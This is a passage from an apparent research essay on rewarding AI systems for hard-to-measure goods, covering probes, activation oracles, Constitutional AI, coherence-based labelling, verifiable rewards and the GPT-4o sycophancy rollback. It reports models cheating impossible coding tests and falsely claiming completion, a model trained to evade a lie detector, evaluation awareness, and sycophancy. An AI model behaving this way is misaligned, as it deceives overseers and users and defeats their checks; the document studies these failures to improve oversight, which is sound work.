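Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Cooney's work is the best evidence so far that a detector's success on convenient cases doesn't reliably predict its success on others, though the researcher still knew each belief in advance. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also tests probes on kinds of lie absent from their training. It counts a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and answers the question correctly without that instruction, so someone again has to know the correct answer.

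### Models that describe activations

A probe answers one fixed question. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An activation oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study that takes activations and a question in plain English, and answers in plain English. Part of its training is to predict the text before or after the point where the researchers took the activations, which needs no human labels and works on almost any text. The researchers test an oracle on fine-tuned models that were not used in its training, asking about things those models encode but the text does not mention.

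Activation oracles are the closest anyone has come to building the SmartVault's reporter, and they share its difficulty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text alone. Its answers can then match those of an oracle that really reads the model's conclusions, much as the human simulator's answers matched the direct translator's. The paper proposes using better training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers at once, but predicts that these changes will only partly relieve the problem.

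An oracle can also miss information that is in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what the oracle can express, and examines fine-tuned oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts. When an oracle answers that a concept is absent, the answer may therefore reflect the oracle's own training rather than the model under study.

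*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. The researchers ask twice, switching the order of the two options, because the order can affect the oracle's answer. They built the model for this purpose, so they have some idea of what the oracle should find. An overseer asking the same question about an ordinary commercial model would not have that knowledge to check the answer against.

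### When the reading becomes the reward

Suppose developers penalized a model whenever a probe indicated that it believed something other than what it said. The activations would then be part of *o*(*a*), the information that reaches the evaluator. This would be an improvement, because two answers with the same text could receive different scores. But training would act on the activations as well as the words, so the model could score better either by becoming honest or by learning to represent the matter in a form the probe doesn't detect.

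The second of these outcomes is possible. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading knowledge that a model won't reveal, and also a model that the researchers trained to evade it. They recommend using the reading as one signal among several. Because they trained for evasion deliberately, the experiment cannot show how often a model would learn to evade the method when developers only meant to reward honesty. Roger and colleagues did not test their detectors under this kind of pressure, but they suggested doing so.

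Selecting answers by a probe's score can expose the probe's errors even if the model never changes. Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to pick the best of the 1,000 sampled answers to each question. At least one sampled answer was right for 44.3 per cent of the questions, but the probe chose a right one for only 23.7 per cent, hardly better than the 21.2 per cent the models got right with their usual single answer. Among so many candidates, there was often a wrong answer that the probe scored higher than any right one. Bob had the same problem when the number of plans grew from three to a million. The SmartVault's planner would constantly test a reporter in this way, by searching for plans that get a good report.

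Readings of a model's internal states are safer when developers use them only on finished models, the kind of check Ngo proposed. But this safety advantage gradually disappears if developers keep discarding models that fail and releasing ones that pass.

### An altered camera and a good life

Nearly every question in these experiments was a plain matter of fact, such as whether someone had altered the SmartVault's camera. Such a question has one answer, and that answer affects what happens later. If the camera shows a photograph, whoever opens the vault will find it empty, so a system that predicts the world well needs to represent the truth as well as what viewers believe. Researchers can also stage cases and check the answers. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes its approach as limited to questions about concrete outcomes that are clear to people. That would be enough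 to discover that an AI running a power plant was buying electricity instead of generating it, but it might not be enough to judge early research whose value nobody can recognise until the whole problem is solved.

Suppose a model has read the diaries of a man who has a comfortable job, sees almost nobody, and rates his life at eight out of ten. The model may represent that he would say his life is going well and that his sister would say it isn't. It may also represent that someone who judges lives by pleasure would agree with him, and that someone who judges them by friendship would agree with her. Each of these viewpoints gives a definite answer and never contradicts itself, so each has a CCS loss of zero. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to contain many such viewpoints, because predicting what people write on the internet requires tracking what different political groups,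 cultures and famous people believe.

In the camera example, later events support one viewpoint over the others. But the man and his sister might agree about everything that has happened and will happen to him, and still disagree about whether his life is good. In that case, the model may not represent any answer beyond theirs, and a probe would return a number even so.

Labels would not uncover an answer either. If raters labelled only lives that everyone agrees about, every viewpoint would fit the labels, and the probe's output for this man would depend on which viewpoint happened to stand out in the activations. If they also labelled disputed lives, the probe would learn the raters' own view of what matters. People may have good reasons to adopt that view, but they would be choosing it, not finding it inside the model. A reliable reading could supply facts that bear on the choice, such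 as whether the man believed what he wrote in his diary or has given up hoping for company.

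## Experiments that let a model's own judgement set the reward

Developers can use a model's understanding of what is good for people, whether or not the model cares about it, by letting the model do the grading. In Bob's case, the strong system's estimates of the three plans would replace his ratings as the reward, and training would favour the briefing.

Letting a model's own judgement set the reward is the practical form of value learning. It could help with goods that are hard to measure, because a grading model, unlike human raters, might improve as fast as the models it grades. The grading model would still have access only to *o*(*a*), the information that reaches the evaluator. But some goods are hard to measure mainly because raters are hurried, ignorant or easily charmed, and a model might do better on all three counts.

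### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label which answers were harmful, so they replaced those labels with a short list of written principles called a constitution.

The researchers started with a model that human feedback had already made helpful, and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model usually complied. They then told it to criticise its answer using a principle picked at random from a set of 16, and to rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They repeated this four times for each prompt, and trained a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

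That model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model chose between them according to a principle. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The language model's probabilities became the labels for training the reward model. If it gave one answer 0.8 and the other 0.2, the reward model learned to prefer the first with 80% probability rather than with certainty. Apart from the use of AI feedback on harm, the process was ordinary RLHF.

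People still supplied a good deal.

| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of which answer is more helpful | 135,296 | 0 |
| Judgements of which answer is less harmful | 0 | 182,831 |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm, for those judgements | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Principles | 16 | 0 |

Researchers also wrote examples to show the model how to criticise and revise. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the constitutional model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for harm. It also almost never dodged a question. The older model often did so because raters had rewarded evasive answers to objectionable requests. A few written sentences, together with what the model already understood, corrected much of this systematic error in the human feedback. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers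 had by then told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections, while the older model had trained on judgements from before that change.

After too much training, the model became overly harsh, or padded its replies to hostile questions with assurances that the person was "valid, valued, and cared for", apparently because the reward model overrated this sort of language. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the principles, averaging over all 16 of them, and limiting how confident the labels could be. They could do this because the problem was easy to see, since such assurances are obviously out of place in an answer about terrorism.

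People can recognise nearly all of the harms in these experiments. The results show that a model's reading of a principle can replace tens of thousands of human judgements, and can be more consistent with what the developers meant. They are not evidence that the model recognises harms that people would miss. Bai and colleagues wrote that the wider hope depends on the supervisor keeping pace in ability with the system it supervises and staying aligned with what people intend.

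### Reasons where the instructions run out

Anthropic's earlier constitution for its Claude models listed separate principles. The one it published in January 2026 mostly explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including sample conversations, answers that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can use all of this data to train later versions of Claude, so an earlier model's judgement can influence how a later one behaves.

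Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, expect good judgement, combined with a few well-understood rules, to generalise better than unexplained rules. They give the example of training Claude to recommend professional help whenever an emotional subject comes up, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might then conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and behave accordingly elsewhere.

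If they are right, this helps with the gap in premise 3, since two systems with the same training score could behave differently afterwards, and explaining the reasons might favour the better one. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on judgement reduces predictability, transparency and "evaluability" somewhat. Anyone can check whether a reply recommended a therapist, but it is much harder to check whether it gave weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, as they want Claude to do. The training target now explicitly includes goods that are hard to measure, so a person or a model has to judge how well an answer serves them.

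Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's judgement as final. The constitution places support for human oversight above Claude's other ethical commitments, because training is imperfect and any version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. Anthropic also warns readers to expect its models to behave differently from what it intends, and says that methods that work now might fail as models become more capable.

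OpenAI moved in a similar direction when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped much of its detailed style guidance and organised the rest around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, would fit easily into the right-hand column of Christiano's 2019 list.

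The revised Spec also limits what a model may do with its understanding of a person. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects both optimising for immediate approval and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant facts or to more time for thought, and raise these where appropriate. It should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. For Bob, this would mean telling him what the pitch leaves out and letting him decide whether to vote for Alice. Developers still have to train the system to inform him without steering him, which is the good that was hard to measure in the first place.

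Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples in the Spec have answers that several considerations all support, so they teach little about difficult cases. Examples with obvious answers are also the ones everybody can grade, and a model may learn to handle them perfectly for different reasons, just as the SmartVault's two reporters agreed on every case that people could label.

OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise the principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

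### Labels that fit together

Constitutional AI still relied on human labels for helpfulness. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid using any human labels. They gave a pretrained model a set of unlabelled questions and searched for the labels that fitted together best, as judged by the model.

Their method is called internal coherence maximization, or ICM. A set of labels scores well if the model, shown all but one of them, can confidently predict the one that is missing. It loses points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. For a set *D* of questions *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, the score is

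*U*(*D*) = α × Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled questions) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. With thousands of questions, nobody could try every combination. The search therefore starts from a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or changes one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises *U*, and occasionally one that lowers it, so as not to get stuck early on.

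Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with claims about whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and whether writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. The probabilities below are invented.

| More harmless of the first pair | More harmless of the second pair | Probability of each label, given the other | Sum of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Correct code | 0.95 | −0.10 |
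| Lying | Hacking the tests | 0.60 | −1.02 |
| Honesty | Hacking the tests | 0.05 | −5.99 |

The labels in the middle row are also coherent, since they consistently rank the options by how harmful they are. The top row fits better only because the question contains the word "harmless" and the model can interpret that word. Coherence narrows the choice to a few concepts, and the wording of the question determines which one the labels follow. CCS, the earlier search for consistent probes, did not use mutual prediction to help narrow the choice.

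Wen and colleagues then used the labels to prompt or train the same pretrained models, and compared the results with those from other labels.

| Task | What settled the right answer | Accuracy with other labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | Known solutions, with a model checking the steps | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | The benchmark's answers | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
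| Which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless? | Majority vote of four people | 65.5% (one person's label per question) | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | What the bloggers had reported about themselves | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

CCS scored between 53 and 67 per cent on the first three tasks. The researchers thought their own results looked too good to be true, so they deleted the correct labels from the data files and ran the search again. One of them also reproduced the findings with a different model and separate code.

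The blog task is the most interesting for premise 2. Five people who tried it were right only about 60 per cent of the time, so labels from people would have been a poor guide. The search brought out the model's ability to do better without using any correct labels, and the researchers could confirm this because the bloggers had recorded a fact that the judges couldn't see. The task on misconceptions is also encouraging, because labels that followed popular belief would have been consistent with each other too, yet the search mostly found the truth. But a benchmark can include only mistakes that people have already noticed, and a good deal of human writing corrects the misconceptions in this one.

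In the comparison of chatbot answers, four other human judgements supplied the standard, so the result doesn't show that ICM outperformed human judgement in general. ICM predicted what most people would prefer better than single human labels did, perhaps because it smoothed out the disagreements between individuals. Labels from GPT-4o, a finished commercial chatbot, gave 65.2 per cent on the same task, about the same as the single human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train such chatbots may limit how well they judge. If so, a model fresh from pretraining could be a better grader than one already trained to please raters.

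They also used the method to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and a reward model learned from those labels. The resulting assistant did as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. But the final scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, a closely related model, so the test could easily have missed faults that the Claude models share.

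ICM fails when the concept doesn't stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem containing the word "sun", and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model had no way of knowing about this preference, and it could apply a coherent standard of good poetry instead. The failure was obvious because the researchers knew which poems should win. If Bob has an unusual idea of a good society, ICM might return a coherent verdict based on a more usual one, and its score wouldn't show the substitution. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model interprets a constitution as they intended.

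*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why these methods can work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, so the most coherent labels take the fewest bits to describe, given what the pretrained model already expects. The paper proves that self-improvement succeeds when those expectations closely approximate the process that generates the data. That is a reasonable assumption for arithmetic, since most written sums are right. But if people widely misunderstand a good, the most coherent labels may reproduce the misunderstanding. The messier datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* exposed a similar weakness.

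### Asking for a better evaluator than any used

Another approach keeps the flawed evaluators but tells the model about their flaws. Suppose Bob's system were trained on ratings from several readers, with a note on how easily a warm pitch sways each reader. Developers could then ask it for work that would satisfy a reader whom a warm pitch never sways, even though no such reader had rated anything. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on two small tasks.

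In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on political articles written from four points of view: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. A label in each prompt named the article's point of view. At test time, the researchers asked for an "unbiased" article instead. On 1,350 new pairs of prompts, the model was even-handed 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without the labels and 49.4 per cent for one trained with the labels shuffled.

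However, the original model scored 82.0 per cent before this training, though it also refused more often. The result shows that labels can limit the damage from biased data, but not that they can produce a better judge than the original model. The evaluator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the numbers as a sign only of the direction of the effect.

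In the other task, the model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* stood for how suggestible the evaluator was, as disclosed by a label in the prompt. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. At test time, the label described an evaluator who gave no credit for false agreement.

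| | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row combine two different outcomes. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, while in the other three it kept its original habit of agreeing.

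The formula also shows that the test was easier than it sounds. Whenever *s* was below 1, honesty earned more reward than agreement, so training included plenty of evaluators who rewarded the right answer. The model had to extend that pattern to stricter evaluators rather than learn honesty from evaluators who all punished it. The political task had a similar advantage, because the training articles lay on both sides of the even-handed position.

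The approach is still a useful answer to the strong reading of premise 3. A model that learns to follow an evaluator's predictable mistakes may at least learn that they are that evaluator's mistakes, and leave them out on request. But developers can only describe weaknesses they know about. And a model asked to satisfy an ideal judge might instead imagine a very careful person, like the thorough viewer who checked every known weakness in the SmartVault's camera. It would then keep the mistakes that even careful people make.

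### When two models disagree

A grader may share its student's mistakes, so a grader that makes different ones could help expose them. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question, then had a second model read the answer and measured how improbable it was according to that second model. When the answer is a single word fragment, the measure is 1 divided by the probability the second model assigns to it, so a probability of 0.5 gives 2 and a probability of 0.01 gives 100. In one example, the first model confidently gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second model assigned that date a low probability.

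Gorbett and Jana scored each signal by the chance that it is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, disagreement averaged 0.73, while the first model's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. Pairing two models of equal size from different developers worked as well on MMLU as pairing a weak model with a strong one, which suggests that variety mattered more than ability. On school mathematics, disagreement scored only 0.62.

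Asking the second model whether the answer was correct worked much less well, and on most of the tests it was barely better than guessing. This suggests that simply asking a small model for its verdict is an unreliable way to use it as a judge. The model's probabilities can contain information that its verdict leaves out, and probes are also meant to extract such information. The models tested were mostly small by current standards, so larger ones may judge better when asked.

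Disagreement between two models gives no signal when both make the same mistake. On one set of trivia questions, with two models of nearly equal accuracy, the signal fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. If two models each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer on 15 of them, disagreement can expose at most five of each model's errors. Different companies train their models on much of the same human writing, so the models may be most likely to share errors where that writing most consistently makes the same mistake.

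When two models disagree about hard-to-measure goods, it doesn't necessarily mean that either has made an error. They might differ over whether the comfortable, solitary man with the diary has a good life because one gives more weight to friendship. That disagreement would still be a good reason to ask a person.

### Training against the grader

A grader that scores ordinary answers correctly can still misjudge the answers a model learns to give during training. The "valid, valued, and cared for" replies are a mild example. In the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general drawback of removing people from the training loop. As rewards depend less on independent evidence, they become more vulnerable to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation. If the policy, the grader and the source of new tasks all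 adapt to one another, scores inside the loop can keep rising while performance by any outside standard stalls or declines.

Using the same model as student and grader makes some of these problems worse. A student has to learn how human raters go wrong, but when the grader is the same model, the student may already represent its habits. If the grader gives higher scores to confident conclusions, the student can probably write them. In terms of Theorem 5.1, such mistakes are learnable almost from the start. A grader from another model family, or one that sees test results and other outside evidence, would be harder to predict. Giving the grader an opponent's criticisms, as in debate, might also help if the critic has information the grader lacks.

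ICM's chatbot trained for 250,000 episodes against its unsupervised reward model without an obvious collapse, which is some evidence that this danger is manageable at that scale. It also learned faster than the assistant trained on human labels. That is good if the reward model is right, but the chatbot would also learn faster if the reward were merely easier to satisfy.

### How a model could prove the better judge

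A convincing test would use something valuable that people judge badly at first but can assess later with great effort. The blog task worked this way, with the bloggers' own reports as the hidden answer. To test judgements about what makes people well informed, researchers could write 1,000 pairs of briefings on subjects too recent for the model's training data. The model and a panel of people would each choose the briefing in every pair that would leave readers better informed. Months later, the readers would take long examinations and hear the best case from every side, to establish what they had learned and where a briefing had misled them.

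Whose judgement sets the reward matters only for pairs on which the model and the panel disagree. Suppose they agree on 900 pairs, and the slow check supports the model's choice on 70 of the other 100. The model's overall accuracy would be only four percentage points higher than the panel's, but on the disputed pairs the model would be right more than twice as often as the panel.

Researchers would then have to train a system using the grader's judgement as the reward, and run the slow check again on what that system writes. If the grader still beat the panel on the new briefings, it would have passed the test that matters for using it in training. If its advantage disappeared, it might still be useful for checking finished systems, but not for rewarding them. The slow check has to stay out of the training data throughout, or the grader may learn to predict the check's results instead of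 what is good.

People's agreement with the model would be stronger evidence if they reached the same conclusion after hearing able opponents, kept to it for years, and could explain what they had previously overlooked. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the model had simply persuaded them, since models can also persuade people of falsehoods.

Even that has a limit for questions about a good life or a just society. A model might be much better than any person at predicting what people will conclude after long reflection. Someone who thinks that such reflection settles what is good could reasonably accept the model's judgement as better than ours. But if people can reflect for years and still be wrong, successful predictions alone, however many, wouldn't show that its judgement is better.

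## What deployed systems show

The experiments with weak supervisors, debates and probes all relied on researchers who already had the right answers. Nobody has all the right answers for a deployed system, but companies train these systems for many kinds of work, some much easier to check than others. If the argument is right, systems should do best where their work is easy to check reliably, and their most persistent faults should appear where the training signal depends on somebody's impression.

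| Work | What provides the verdict | How soon | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Seconds to hours | Whether anyone understands the proof |
| Computer program | A set of tests | Seconds to minutes | Inputs that nobody tested |
| Forecast | The event itself | Days to years | Anything that nobody records |
| Chatbot answer | A user's or rater's reaction | Seconds | Whether the answer did the user any good |
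| Research report | Expert reviewers | Weeks | Mistakes that the reviewers share |

### How a mechanical check becomes a reward

A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from a mechanical check. Developers give a model a mathematics problem with a known answer, and a short program compares the model's answer with the known one. For code, the program runs a set of tests. Yang and colleagues list other sources, including acceptance by a proof checker, the result of a game, and visible changes in an environment where the model acts. People still write many of the problems, answers and tests, but nobody has to judge each attempt, so the model can practise on far more attempts than human raters could judge.

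One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same problem several times. It then compares each attempt's reward, *r*ᵢ, with those of the whole group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and attempts with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an *A* of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

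An RLHF rater has to judge whether an answer is good. When a check determines the reward instead, developers don't have to follow the model's reasoning, or even be able to solve the problem themselves, as long as they trust the check.

### A proof that nobody has read

The most striking result of 2026 in a field where results can be checked mechanically is a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was proposed in 1859. The hypothesis says that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

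In 2025, AI systems were still far from solving a major open problem in mathematics. That year, mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem by improving a longstanding lower bound on the share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that an internal OpenAI model then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which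 concerns the equations for fluid motion.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right version of the full problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

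The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge released no readable paper. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library had confirmed the proof. They checked whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles and proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in the kernel. They announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

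People had to understand the short statement and trust a kernel that experts can inspect, but they didn't have to read the 17 million lines. This counts decisively against one popular version of the argument, in which AI can't reliably go beyond what people can check for themselves. The argument survives if "evaluator" has the wider meaning from premise 2, which includes proof checkers. The limit is then on what any trusted check can establish by the time developers need the signal.

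A checker can supply the reward during training, and it can let people and models discard failed attempts while they work on a problem. The Riemann proof is direct evidence only of the second use, because Alpöge's account doesn't separate the effect of training on checked proofs from everything else that contributed to Claude's performance.

Lean's kernel can't check whether a proof helps anyone understand why the hypothesis is true, which is much of what mathematicians want from a proof. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects it to take years to distil the ideas. But it may be too early to call this a clear example of the gap, because Alpöge released the code within days of completing the proof and expects others to simplify it greatly, perhaps very soon. If models soon help to write an account that number theorists find illuminating, they will have helped to produce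 something valuable that can't be checked mechanically.

### Proofs about ordinary software

Proof checkers can also verify ordinary software, once somebody has written down exactly what the program should do. Such work has usually taken experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

A test can only show that a program works on the inputs somebody tried, while a proof can cover every input of a given kind. For most programs, proving that no input will cause a crash has taken too much work to be practical. If models that can write long formal proofs make it practical, some properties like this that are hard to measure now will become measurable. That would fulfil part of the hope that AI could do the measuring, though only for properties that people can define exactly.

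The definitions still matter a great deal. Suppose a proof shows that a code library cannot crash with a memory error when a single-threaded program gives it any input up to a set size. A company that uses the library might run several threads, or care more about whether an attacker can read its customers' passwords. Someone has to decide which properties count as security for that company, and the proof checker can't help with that decision.

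### Rewards that arrive with the event

Developers can also train a model on forecasts and score them once the events have happened. Suppose the model gives an event probability *p*, and *y* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A common penalty is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)². If the model's real estimate is *q*, the penalty it should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

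The second term on the right doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. With *q* = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.25 for an exaggerated forecast of 0.9, even if a human reader might have preferred the exaggerated one.

Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis show how scoring a model against outcomes differs from asking for people's approval. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and as recently as July their estimate had been in the 2040s. When someone asked Claude about the chance of success within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Most raters would probably have approved of that answer. But because success came within the window,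 the answer gets a Brier penalty of 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, but over thousands of questions, a model trained on Brier scores would learn to depart from expert opinion wherever that opinion is predictably wrong.

This solves much of the problem in Theorem 5.1 of Friedl and colleagues, because the outcome doesn't share the evaluator's mistakes. The main drawback is delay, which developers can reduce by asking a model about events from the months after its training text ends, as long as none of the later news reaches the model.

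Forecasting questions have limits besides delay. A question about crime has to resolve on some record, such as the number of burglaries the police report next year. A model trained on it will learn to predict the police's figures, including any effect of officers discouraging complaints, so Christiano's distinction between reported crime and crime still applies. If a city adopts one of five policies, nobody finds out what the other four would have done. Bob could learn from a well-trained forecaster whether Alice is likely to raise taxes. He could also ask whether he will regret his vote in ten years, but that question resolves on what he says then, which Alice's advisers may have influenced.

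The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Bowkis and colleagues explain why capability is easier to test than safety. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and try again, but they can't safely give a powerful model a chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would. If both are right, verifiable rewards may help AI systems gain knowledge faster while doing much less to help people check those systems' goals.

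### When passing the test is impossible

A set of tests is a weaker check than a proof. A sorting program that is tested on only three lists can pass by storing the three answers. Developers look for this behaviour by setting tasks that can be passed only by cheating.

Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from the system cards that companies publish with their models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29 per cent of samples that it had completed the task. The figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model was more honest. They also don't show how often either model cheated in ordinary use, where most tasks have a real solution. Both companies have since released newer models.

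The figures support a moderate reading of premise 3. Training rewards code that passes tests and reports that satisfy people, and these models often pursued both when doing the job properly was impossible. But Opus 4.7 did not try to cheat in 55 per cent of cases. A system that always pursued the score would have tried in those cases too, unless it saw no way to succeed. Bowkis and colleagues add that such behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks. Those are also the tasks on which people most need to rely on a model's account of what it did.

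A research report is an account of this kind, and its readers often have little other evidence. Bowkis and colleagues list overselling incomplete work among the errors that current models already make in research. If somebody else has measured the result, such as how much a new training method improves a model, readers can check the report against that measurement. But each measurement may require an expensive training run, so a model can test far fewer ideas this way than with a proof checker that finishes in seconds.

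### The update that flattered people

The best-documented case of a faulty signal in a consumer product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased people at the expense of honesty or usefulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

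OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how this can happen even if neither signal changes.

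| Answer | Primary signal | User's thumb | Combined, weighted 80/20 | Combined, weighted 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Training favours the candid answer if the primary signal has more than two-thirds of the weight, and flattery if it has less. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

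The model generally did well in automated evaluations, including those of its behaviour, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations for release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over the testers' impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

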